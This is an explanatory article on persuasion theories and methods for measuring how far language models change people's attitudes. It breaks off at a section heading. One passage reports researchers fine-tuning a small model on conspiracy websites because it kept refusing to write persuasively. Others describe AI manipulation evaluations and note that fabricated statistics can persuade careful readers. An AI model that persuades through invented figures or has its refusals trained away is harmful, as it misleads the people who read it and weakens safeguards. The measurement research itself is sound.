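# Social-psychology models of persuasion and the measurement of language-model persuasiveness

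## Attitude change and how it is measured for language models

Persuasion research is the branch of social psychology that studies how messages change what people think, feel and do. For most of its history, the messages came from people, in speeches, newspaper articles, advertisements and health campaigns. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers have used the same methods to measure how much language models can change the opinions of people who read their text or talk with them. Writers often conflate three questions: whether AI changes minds, by what mental process, and whether a given test can detect that process.

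In psychology, an *attitude* is a person's evaluation of something, such as an object, an idea or a policy. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), following the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, defines *attitude change* as a change in the direction or strength of that evaluation. A driver's attitude to a congestion charge changes direction if she opposed it and comes to favour it, and changes strength if her mild opposition becomes firm. Experimenters cannot observe an evaluation directly, so they ask people to state it, usually by picking a number on a scale of agreement.

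*Persuasion* is influence through communication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority, but excludes force and coercion. Under this definition, a sound argument and a flattering falsehood both count as persuasion if the aim is to change a belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses *manipulation* for influence that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. This distinction depends on how influence works, which is much harder to measure than the size of the change it produces.

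A *large language model* is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. A *prompt* is the input the model works from. In a persuasion experiment, it usually includes an instruction, hidden from the participant, about which side to argue and how. *Post-training* is the stage after the initial training on text, in which developers refine the model's behaviour with further examples or with rewards for good answers. Both prompts and post-training can affect how persuasive a model is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training. One moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale and the other by about 9. A finding about "GPT-4o" therefore describes one version of it under particular prompts.

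A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models cheaply and repeatedly. The scorer is often a *judge model*, a language model that rates texts or estimates their effect in place of people. Many benchmarks for persuasion and manipulation involve no human readers. Akbulut and colleagues consider this a basic limitation because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view.

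### The before-and-after experiment

Most studies with human participants use the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, read a message or talk with a chatbot, and rate the statement again. The researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that did not receive the persuasive message. They assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups start out alike on average.

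Suppose people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the closure | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The group that talked to the chatbot moved by 12 percentage points and the control group, which heard no arguments, moved by 3, so the chatbot's effect is 9 points. People answer differently the second time for many reasons, such as having had longer to think or forgetting which number they chose. The control group's change is an estimate of how much the chatbot group would have moved anyway.

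To compare studies with different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the mean. If attitudes in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 9-point effect is 0.36 standard deviations. Some analysts instead divide by the standard deviation of the changes in people's attitudes. If that is 15 points, the same effect becomes 0.60, which a reader who does not check the denominator may mistake for a much stronger result.

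The 9 percentage points are an average distance along the scale, and do not mean that 9% of participants changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or 30% of them by 30 points and the rest not at all. Other studies measure the share of people who agree with a claim. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24.4% of a control group agreed with a propaganda article's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a version by GPT-3, an early language model. Converting that difference of 19 percentage points into distance along a scale would require the individual answers. Bengio and colleagues list both kinds of effect in one table, and caution that the studies measured them in different ways.

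The direction of the scale also complicates measurement. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), the chatbot always argued against the participant's initial stance, so successful persuasion lowered the scores of initial supporters and raised those of initial opponents. The researchers therefore subtracted initial supporters' scores from 100, so that an increase always meant movement towards the chatbot's position. A supporter who moved from 80 to 60 was recorded as moving from 20 to 40. Designs like this especially need a control group, because people who start near one end of a scale have more room to drift towards the middle than away from it. If the chatbot always argues for the other side, this random drift looks like persuasion.

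The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with no persuasive conversation. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the model about travel, because half of the study's twelve topics concerned dealings between people and AI chatbots, and merely using a chatbot might shift opinions on those. Akbulut and colleagues set a stricter comparison. Their control participants turned over information cards that favoured one side, so the difference between groups isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A five-point effect relative to these cards could therefore indicate a more persuasive model than a nine-point effect relative to no persuasive conversation.

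### Anthropic's 2024 measurement and its successors

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) reports one of the first such measurements by an AI company. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, and wrote 56 claims covering both sides of each. For each claim, three people each wrote a defence of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts, one of which allowed them to invent facts. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. The score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers for each argument and then over arguments and prompts. In total, 3,832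 people took part.

Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class, and the arguments of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, did not differ significantly from those of the human writers, who were not experts in persuasion. With three readers per argument and a coarse scale, this result does not establish that the two were equally persuasive. Most participants kept their original rating or raised it by one point on the seven-point scale, which is a sixth of its range, or about 17 percentage points. The researchers suspected that people anchored on their first answer, which would shrink the measured effect, and that some reported a shift to seem persuadable, which would inflate it.

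In an unusual control condition, participants read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly moved. This is good evidence that they were not clicking at random. But the condition could not show how far opinions on the real topics drift without any argument. People who have never thought about a topic such as ethics in space may well waver when asked about it twice, even if they have no reason to waver on a fact they are certain of.

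Later studies replaced the single message with a conversation and the small panel of readers with many thousands of crowd-workers, people who take part in online studies for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for between two and ten turns. Participants answered three attitude items on a 0–100 scale before and after. The researchers estimated the effect with a regression, in essence

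$$\text{after} = a + b \cdot \text{treated} + c \cdot \text{before} + \text{error},$$

where *treated* is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, and *b* is the effect in percentage points. Since chance formed the groups, the *before* term does not change what *b* estimates. It makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in where people end up is variation in where they began. The team also had to deal with the 2–4% of participants who dropped out after learning their task. If a chatbot annoys its opponents into leaving, those who remain will look persuaded. The researchers reran the analysis on the assumption that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

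The average effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Either figure could fairly be reported as a measure of how persuasive AI is, so comparing headline results requires checking who was in each sample.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured people's choices as well as their stated opinions. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read the cards, and then rated the belief again. They then chose whether to make two commitments with real stakes, one in principle and one of money. The results differed between subject areas and between countries, so a score from one setting is a poor basis for predicting the score in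 another.

### Convincing texts and changed minds

Measuring attitude change is expensive. A cheaper method is to show people a text and ask how convincing it is, which measures *perceived persuasiveness*. Noels and colleagues class this as a proxy, since a reader can rate an argument highly without changing their opinion. For example, a reader who already agrees completely may find the text compelling but can't agree any more than they already do.

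Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude afterwards, after correcting for measurement error. They took this as support for using such ratings when preparing campaigns. The correlation gives weaker support than it seems to, because a correlation across people may not hold across messages. In an invented example, two texts have three readers each. Readers of text A rate it 5, 6 and 7 out of 7 and shift by 2, 5 and 8 points. Readers of text B rate it 4, 5 and 6 and shift by 5, 8 and 11 points. The correlation over the six readers is 0.45, close to the real figure, yet A has the higher average rating while B shifts its readers further, by an average of 8 points against 5. Choosing the text with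 the higher rating would mean choosing the less persuasive one, and ranking language models by such ratings could lead to the same error.

Ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness can fall without a visible drop in attitude change. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views, in some cases with access to their heart rate and pupil size. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the chatbot could read these signals. Participants rated the later conversations as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. Because the revelation always came at the midpoint, fatigue or familiarity could equally explain the lower ratings. A sample of 24 could also miss a modest difference in attitude change.

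A judge model's score is an even less direct measure of attitude change, because it is a program's estimate of how people would rate a text or respond to it. Such scores need to be checked against human data, and those the Anthropic team tried in 2024 correlated poorly with human judgments.

### Why the size of an effect does not reveal the process

Even a flawless experiment on attitude change leaves the second question open. Two participants in the car-ban example could both move from 40 to 52 for different reasons. One might examine the chatbot's figures on road deaths and find no flaw, while the other might notice that there were many figures and assume the case was solid. Both would contribute equally to the average. Processes can also cancel out. An expert's name may persuade some readers and make others wary, leaving a mean effect near zero even though the name influenced both groups.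 How attitudes change matters in practice because psychologists expect attitudes based on close examination of arguments to last longer.

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland ran experiments for the US Army on the effects of war propaganda. Afterwards, he and his colleagues at Yale built a research programme around "who said what to whom", meaning the source, the message and the audience. In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles attributed to either credible sources, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or less credible ones, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The articles with credible sources were more persuasive at first, but the difference faded within weeks. An earlier experiment with soldiers had found that a message giving both sides worked better on educated men and on those who began opposed, while a one-sided message worked better on less educated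 men who already agreed. The Yale group supposed that people are persuaded much as they learn a lesson, by attending to a message, understanding it and then accepting it. Their work identified many influences on persuasion but no rule for when each would matter, and people often turned out to learn a message well without believing it.

In 1968 Anthony Greenwald proposed that the immediate cause of persuasion is what readers say to themselves as they take in a message. He argued that people remember these thoughts better than the message, and that they come to agree when the thoughts are favourable. Counterarguing, or thinking of objections, prevents agreement. Researchers using this cognitive-response approach could measure a step between the message and the attitude rating by asking people to list their thoughts and counting how many were for and against. The approach explained less well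 why readers who barely think about a message still change their attitudes. To account for those readers, Chaiken in 1980, and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in their 1986 statement of a rival model, described two kinds of processing, one that examines the arguments and one that relies on simpler signals such as the speaker's apparent expertise.

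## The elaboration-likelihood and heuristic-systematic models

By the late 1970s, researchers had found that expert speakers were sometimes more persuasive than laypeople, sometimes equally persuasive, and occasionally less so. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued that these findings could all be right, because the same feature of a message may affect people who think it through differently from people who barely pay attention. Their elaboration-likelihood model (ELM) describes when each kind of processing should dominate. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model (HSM) draws much the same distinction but differs on how the two kinds of processing combine and when people stop thinking.

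### The elaboration-likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want their attitudes to be correct, at least by their own standards, but cannot examine every message they receive. They define *elaboration* as how much a person thinks about the arguments relevant to an issue. It is a continuum from ignoring the arguments to comparing each one with what the person already knows and incorporating the result into their view of the issue.

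In the car-ban example, the participant who examined the chatbot's figures on road deaths changed her attitude by thinking about the arguments, which is called the *central route*. Someone who agreed because the chatbot cited a professor of transport would have taken the *peripheral route*, in which a *cue*, here the professor's title, sways a reader who does not weigh the arguments. The two routes are the ends of the continuum, and most people fall somewhere between them.

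Where a reader falls depends on motivation and ability. Influences on motivation include the personal relevance of the topic, a warning that someone is about to try to persuade the reader, and the reader's *need for cognition*, the personality trait of enjoying thinking. Ability depends on how distracted the reader is, how easy the text is to understand, and what the reader already knows. The central route requires both motivation and ability. A resident who cares a great deal about the closure but cannot follow the traffic statistics may have to rely on the professor's title, just like a resident who does not care.

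A reader on the central route assesses what the speaker said, which takes more than thinking hard. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and judges each answer by what he knows of the subject. The other reasons that "c" has come up twice already, so he will try "b". The second student may work hard and may remember every question afterwards, but none of his thinking concerns the subject. A reader can likewise think at length about what a speaker stands to gain without assessing what the speaker said, so reading time and reported effort are weak evidence of which route the reader took.

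A feature of a message can play several roles, depending on how much the reader is thinking. For example, an advertisement for face cream might show a good-looking woman. Her looks act as a cue if readers who are hardly thinking like the cream because they like her. They act as an argument if careful readers treat her skin as evidence that the cream works. Readers who have not decided whether the advertisement deserves their attention may give it more because of her. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe a 1983 experiment in which an attractive source made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, as one would expect if attractiveness made people read more carefully. A feature can also bias the thoughts of people who are already thinking hard, as when a good mood brings favourable thoughts to mind.

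Whether part of a message is an argument or a cue depends on the reader, so it can't be classified without knowing who will read it. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in a mountain landscape and a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about his health would look through the list for information about tar. A teenage smoker who wants to seem tough would find the relevant information in the picture. A teenager who does not smoke might look closely at neither and be mildly impressed by the number of reasons.

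People who take the central route can still be biased or wrong. A couple choosing a mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, so they can weigh the offers more or less objectively. Parents wondering whether their child is a delinquent may think just as hard, but they want the answer to be no. Petty and Cacioppo call the parents' kind of elaboration relatively biased. The bias can come from wanting to reach one conclusion or just from knowing more facts that support one side.

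The model's best-known prediction about consequences is that, among people whose attitudes the same message changes equally, attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist later attack better and guide behaviour more. A reader who works through several arguments draws on what she knows about the issue each time, which strengthens the connections between her attitude and her reasons for it. She can then recall the attitude more easily and defend it with those reasons. She may also trust it more because she remembers having thought about it. Cues can produce lasting attitudes too, but Petty and Cacioppo expect that to take more repetition, as with political posters.

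The early evidence for this prediction was suggestive. In a 1985 experiment that Kruglanski and Thompson discuss, only students who found a proposal personally relevant still held their new attitudes 10 to 14 days later. But the experimenters had paired strong arguments with a prestigious source and weak arguments with an obscure one, so these students could have been remembering either the arguments or the source. In another study, attitudes to the candidates in the 1984 US presidential election predicted voting better among people high in need for cognition, but such people may differ from others in many ways besides how they formed their attitudes.

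### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two strategies for judging whether a message is valid. In *systematic processing*, people try to understand and evaluate the message's arguments. In *heuristic processing*, they apply a rule of thumb learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that people tend to agree with those they like. Such rules save effort, but they lead people to accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently after examining the arguments. Chaiken expected people to rely on these rules when saving effort mattered more to them than being right.

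In her first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with an administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to form a sound opinion, and the others expected to discuss a different one. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic, six arguments changed opinions by about 1.7 points more than two did on a 15-point scale, while the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. Among the others, the likable administrator changed opinions by about 1.4 points more than the unlikable one, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference.

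The statistical evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. Six arguments also persuaded the less involved students more than two did, by about 0.8 points. When Chaiken tested whether involvement altered the effect of the number of arguments, she obtained a *p*-value of 0.24, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The equivalent test for likability gave a *p*-value of 0.25. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two don't differ reliably from each other. Her second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did find a significant difference of this kind. Students with little at stake moved by 4.7 points after one argument from a likable speaker and by 2.2 after five from an unlikable one. Those with more at stake moved by 2.8 and 3.7 points respectively, a slight difference in the opposite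 direction.

In the first experiment Chaiken also used *thought-listing*, the method of the cognitive-response researchers, and gave the students three minutes to write down their thoughts about the administrator's message. Two raters sorted each thought by whether it concerned the message or the administrator and whether it was favourable, unfavourable or neutral. They would count "Reason for trimester not sound logically" as an unfavourable thought about the message. Among involved students, opinion change had a correlation of 0.41 with favourable thoughts about the message and −0.32 with unfavourable ones. Among the other students the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.16. The total number of thoughts did not differ between conditions. However, the students listed their thoughts after giving their opinions, so some thoughts may have been justifications for opinions they had already given.

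About ten days later, an interviewer telephoned the students, ostensibly for a campus survey, and asked for their opinions again. Involved students had largely kept their new opinions. Among uninvolved students who had read the likable administrator's message, opinion change had fallen from 2.6 points to 1.7. This supports the prediction, shared by the ELM and the HSM, that opinion change lasts longer when people think carefully about a message, though the interval was short.

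One result of the Toronto experiment did not fit the idea that only uninvolved people use rules of thumb. Chaiken asked the students how much they typically agreed with people they liked. Among those who had read a single argument from a likable speaker, the more involved students reported relying on that rule more. She suggested that one argument had given them too little information, so they also used the speaker's likability.

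Later versions of the model made room for such cases. In 1989 Chaiken, Akiva Liberman and Eagly proposed that people balance least effort against a *sufficiency threshold*, the degree of confidence they want before settling on a judgement. They keep processing for as long as

$$\text{actual confidence} < \text{desired confidence}.$$

For example, a resident might want to be 70% confident before she answers a survey about the car ban. Hearing that a professor of transport supports it brings her to 75%, so she looks no further. If she then finds out that her own street lies inside the zone, she may want to be 90% confident. She is now 15 points short, so she starts reading the arguments. With the stakes unchanged, a rumour that a bicycle company had paid the professor could also lead her to read them, by lowering her confidence to 50%. If she has no time to read, she will have to close the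 gap with other rules she can apply.

In the HSM the two modes can run at the same time and combine in three ways. Their effects may add up, so that the professor's name and the accident figures each make the resident more favourable. The arguments may override the cue, if they are poor enough to cancel her trust in the professor. Or the cue may bias how she reads the arguments, so that she gives an unclear figure the benefit of the doubt. As Kruglanski and Thompson report, Chaiken and her co-authors conceded that most experiments had shown arguments overriding cues. They replied that the usual design gives additive effects little chance to appear. It pairs experts and non-experts with strong and weak arguments, so in two of the four combinations the cue and the arguments point in opposite directions. Including groups that receive no cue would make it easier to see whether an expert adds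 anything to strong arguments.

The 1989 model also includes aims other than accuracy. People may want to defend a view they already hold or express one that others will approve of. Both kinds of processing can serve any of these aims. Someone defending a view might check an opponent's figures closely for errors or dismiss them immediately because of who published them.

The HSM differs from the ELM mainly in what happens to cues when people think more. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as people examine the arguments more closely. The HSM allows cues to keep or even gain influence, because a person who badly wants to be right may look harder for every available cue. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 experiment in which personal relevance increased the effect of a source's expertise among people with a strong orientation towards certainty. Heuristic processing is also narrower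 than the peripheral route, because it requires a rule that the person has learned, can bring to mind and considers reliable. Pleasant music can make a listener like a product by mere association, which the ELM counts as peripheral but which involves no such rule.

These differences are hard to test. Defenders of the ELM accept that arguments and cues both have some effect at most points on the continuum, and that an expert's name can bias how a careful reader interprets the arguments. An experiment in which both arguments and cues affect persuasion is therefore compatible with either model.

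### Crossing argument strength with involvement

The standard test of whether readers are weighing the arguments is to replace good arguments with poor ones. This should lower agreement considerably among readers who are weighing them and make little difference among those who are not. Researchers therefore vary *argument strength*, meaning how far the arguments evoke favourable thoughts in people who scrutinise them, and *involvement*, meaning how much the issue matters personally to the reader. Both models predict that strength will affect agreement more when involvement is high.

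Chaiken had varied the number of arguments, which leaves an ambiguity, since people can notice that six is a lot without considering any of them. A 1984 experiment examined this possibility. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering policy changes, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Every student heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

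The researchers varied three things independently. The changes would take effect either the following year, when they would affect the listeners, or in ten years. The statement came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school. The arguments were either strong, with data such as a reversal of falling test scores at universities that had introduced the exam, or weak, relying on quotations and anecdotes. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic position.

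The table gives the average attitude in each of the eight groups. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the average over all participants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Eighteen students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High involvement** | | | |
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.625 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
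| **Low involvement** | | | |
| Strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 | −0.195 |

The prediction is about a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. The effect of argument strength is the average for strong arguments minus the average for weak ones:

$$\text{high involvement: } 0.625 - (-0.48) = 1.105$$

$$\text{low involvement: } 0.14 - (-0.195) = 0.335$$

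$$\text{interaction: } 1.105 - 0.335 = 0.77$$

Strong arguments thus had an advantage of more than a standard deviation among students whom the exam would affect, and a third of a standard deviation among the rest. Expertise showed the opposite pattern, with an expert advantage of 0.115 under high involvement and 0.705 under low involvement, an interaction of −0.59.

The same figures show that thinking more does not make people easier to persuade in general. Moving from low to high involvement raised agreement by 0.485 when the arguments were strong and lowered it by 0.285 when they were weak. Averaged over both kinds of argument, involvement raised agreement by only 0.10. An experimenter who used only one kind of argument would have concluded that involvement makes people either easier or harder to persuade, depending on which kind they used.

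Other studies from the same research group found similar patterns. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, reports an experiment with magazine advertisements. Argument quality mattered more when students were involved with the product, and whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens mattered more when they were not. Distraction, which reduces people's ability to think about a message rather than their motivation, made argument quality matter less in a 1976 experiment. Weak arguments became more persuasive and strong ones less so, presumably because distraction interrupted both objections and favourable thoughts.

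The 1981 experiment gives stronger evidence about arguments than about cues. With about 18 students in each group, the interaction between involvement and argument strength was significant (*p* < 0.02), while the interaction between involvement and expertise only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05). Among the less involved students, expertise made a significant difference only when the arguments were weak. Only the two highly involved groups that heard strong arguments differed significantly from students who heard no message. Some of the expert source's apparent effect may therefore have come from students rejecting a report by schoolchildren.

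The researchers also did not measure elaboration itself. They asked students to recall the arguments and found that involvement did not affect how many the students remembered. Recall was also almost unrelated to agreement, with correlations of 0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one. The claim that involved students thought more about the arguments rests on the interaction, and therefore on the assumption that only people who think about arguments respond to their strength.

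### What makes an argument strong

Petty and colleagues used a pretest to choose their arguments. Those that drew mainly favourable thoughts became the strong message, and those that drew mainly counterarguments became the weak one. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, and other critics have objected that this defines strength by its effects. If a strong argument is one to which thoughtful readers respond favourably, then the claim that strong arguments persuade thoughtful readers is close to a tautology. The definition also doesn't help anyone write a strong argument or recognise one.

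Defenders can answer that argument strength is a tool for detecting scrutiny. An experimenter needs two messages that will have different effects on people who scrutinise them, and for that purpose it does not matter why the effects differ. The experiment could still have failed, because the definition does not guarantee that the gap between the messages' effects will shrink when involvement is low, or that the source's expertise will matter more. This is a good defence of the test, but it does less for the model as a theory of persuasion, because a researcher with a new text still has to try it on readers to find out whether its arguments are strong.

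The original materials also differed in the kind of evidence they used, since the strong message relied on data and the weak one on opinions and examples. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examined Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments both empirically and by normative standards, which concern whether an argument is sound. Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters can choose topics for which they can construct strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information". An invented statistic is empirically strong if it impresses people who think about it, even though it is unsound. A chatbot that makes up convincing figures could therefore change minds by the central route, and evidence that its readers thought carefully would not show that it had informed them.

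### Two processes or one

Kruglanski and Thompson challenged the division into two processes. In their *unimodel*, arguments and cues are both evidence, and people use both by the same kind of if-then reasoning. Suppose an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, says the authorities should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and concludes that freon should be. Another believes that whatever experts say is true, and reaches the same conclusion from Dr Smith's credentials. The ELM would assign these listeners to different routes, but both have combined a general belief with a particular fact.

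Many experiments had found that involvement affects arguments and cues differently. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed thirteen prominent studies and found that the cue was usually much shorter than the arguments and usually came before them. In the 1981 experiment, for example, students learned the source of the report in a few words and then listened to eight elaborated arguments. The difference may therefore arise because involved people use information that takes effort to process and uninvolved people use information that is easy to process, whether it is a cue or an argument.

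To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson used a long cue about the source's expertise. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé that presented a Mr Whittaker as a specialist either in university curricula or in physical education for schoolchildren. They then read his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. The attitude scale ran from −4 to 4.

| | Non-expert | Expert | Expert's advantage |
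|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | −0.95 | 0.22 | 1.17 |
| Low involvement | −0.01 | −0.54 | −0.53 |

Expertise mattered more to involved students here, with an interaction of 1.70, whereas in the 1981 experiment it had mattered more to uninvolved ones. In a second experiment, all the students were highly involved, and half had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. The expert had an advantage of 1.45 points among undistracted students but no advantage among distracted ones. A third experiment also tested a two-sentence description of Whittaker, and distraction reduced the effect of his expertise only when the description was long.

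These results refute the idea that information about a source is always easy to use and therefore always matters most to people who are not thinking. They less clearly refute the ELM, in which expertise has no fixed role. Careful readers may treat a detailed record of work on curricula as a reason to believe someone's claims about exams, in which case it would count as an argument under the model. Expertise could also have biased their reading of the letter, which was open to interpretation because it mixed four moderately weak arguments with two strong ones. This defence makes the model harder to refute, because its supporters can reassign a feature to another role after seeing the results. They can limit that freedom by establishing, separately from the feature's effect, how much people are thinking, and by stating beforehand which role they expect the feature to play.

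The standard test remains useful even if the unimodel is right. If strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, that would still indicate that people had processed the arguments. But researchers could no longer infer that people swayed by a source's expertise had thought less, at least not unless the experiment had made the arguments and the information about the source equally long and equally hard to use.

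Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, objected instead to the trade-off between arguments and cues. After a statistical review of earlier experiments, he preferred a model by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people's available attention can expand with the demands of a task. Attention to the arguments then need not reduce attention to their source. Petty replied, in a 1994 paper that Kruglanski and Thompson quote, that the ELM allows arguments and cues to have an effect at once, and that the trade-off concerns their relative weight. He offered several explanations for why cues usually carry less weight when people read carefully. Readers may pay less attention to the cues, for example, or may consider them irrelevant when they state an opinion.

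### Involvement, replication and the size of the effect

The test assumes that involvement changes how much people think but not the direction of their thoughts. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation that examined this assumption in two experiments, reports that earlier studies had produced "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only when people know little about the topic, and its experiments gave this some support. Students hearing about comprehensive exams for the first time therefore suit the test. People with settled political opinions already have objections, and a higher stake may prompt them to use those objections. The ELM allows for this as biased elaboration, but such bias makes the result harder to interpret, because committed opponents may reject strong and weak arguments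 alike even after thinking hard.

In 2015 Christopher Carpenter published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments varying both argument quality and how much the conditions encouraged people to think. On average, the experiments supported the prediction that argument quality matters more when people think more. Pooling reduces the influence of any single small sample. But it cannot fully correct for studies that went unpublished because they found no effect, so new experiments with large samples and a plan fixed in advance are particularly valuable evidence.

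Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments with student participants, repeated a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and a colleague that had used need for cognition in place of involvement. The study similarly predicted that people who enjoy thinking would respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the interaction between argument strength and need for cognition was not reliably different from zero among 2,365 participants. Participants did find the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, a difference that accounted for about 3% of the variation in their ratings, so the failure to replicate did not come from an inability to tell the arguments apart.

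Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 that the replication's procedure had limitations that earlier research could have predicted. In 2017, Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested this claim by running a revised procedure alongside the one from Many Labs 3. They found the interaction only with the revised procedure.

*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole et al., 2017) then repeated this comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The revised procedure again produced the interaction (*p* < 0.001), but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found. It explained 2.5% of the variation that the rest of the analysis left unexplained (plausible range 0.6% to 5.6%). The study did not reproduce the finding that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 procedure, so it remains uncertain why Many Labs 3 failed.

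The replications tested a personality trait, so they are not direct evidence about the larger interaction that Petty and colleagues found in 1981 by telling students that a change would affect them. An instruction may well have a larger effect on how much people think than a difference in temperament does. But an effect of the size found at the nine sites would be hard to detect with 18 people in each group. A language-model study with a sample like that of the early experiments could therefore easily find no interaction even if its readers were processing the arguments as the ELM predicts.

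## How benchmarks build the two routes into their tests

Researchers who study persuasion by language models often cite the elaboration-likelihood model and use it in different ways. Some describe it in their literature review but measure only attitude change. Others turn its two routes into guidelines for writing messages. A few control the route by having a language model try to persuade the same person once with evidence and once with cues. The more a study relies on the theory, the more it matters whether it uses "central" and "peripheral" as Petty and Cacioppo did.

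### Theory as background

The introduction to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* covers both the ELM and the HSM, and identifies as a key issue whether attitude change comes from examining arguments or from superficial cues. The experiment measured only agreement before and after reading. 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states. One group read neutral texts. The others read arguments that GPT-4 or one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had adapted to their age, politics and personal values.

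The researchers trained all three versions on conspiracy websites because the original model kept refusing to write persuasively. They trained two of them further on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, and one of those two also on pairs of arguments in which one had moved readers more than the other. Compared with the conspiracy material alone, training on the arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, measured against the spread of people's changes rather than of their attitudes. Training on the pairs added 0.03 on the same scale, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than the neutral ones did.

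These results show that training can make a small model more persuasive, but not why. The model may have learned to give better reasons, or only to sound more confident. The researchers suggest that opinions on some topics, such as whether social networks make people stupid, moved little because people had already formed them from daily experience. This is plausible, but the study has no measure of what readers were thinking. A version with weak arguments or a thought-listing task would have provided one. The researchers took their second measurement immediately after people read the text, so they could not test whether the changes lasted.

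*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also presents the ELM as background and notes that the route depends on the recipient. Researchers can easily forget this when they use the theory to produce or label texts.

### Theory as writing guidelines

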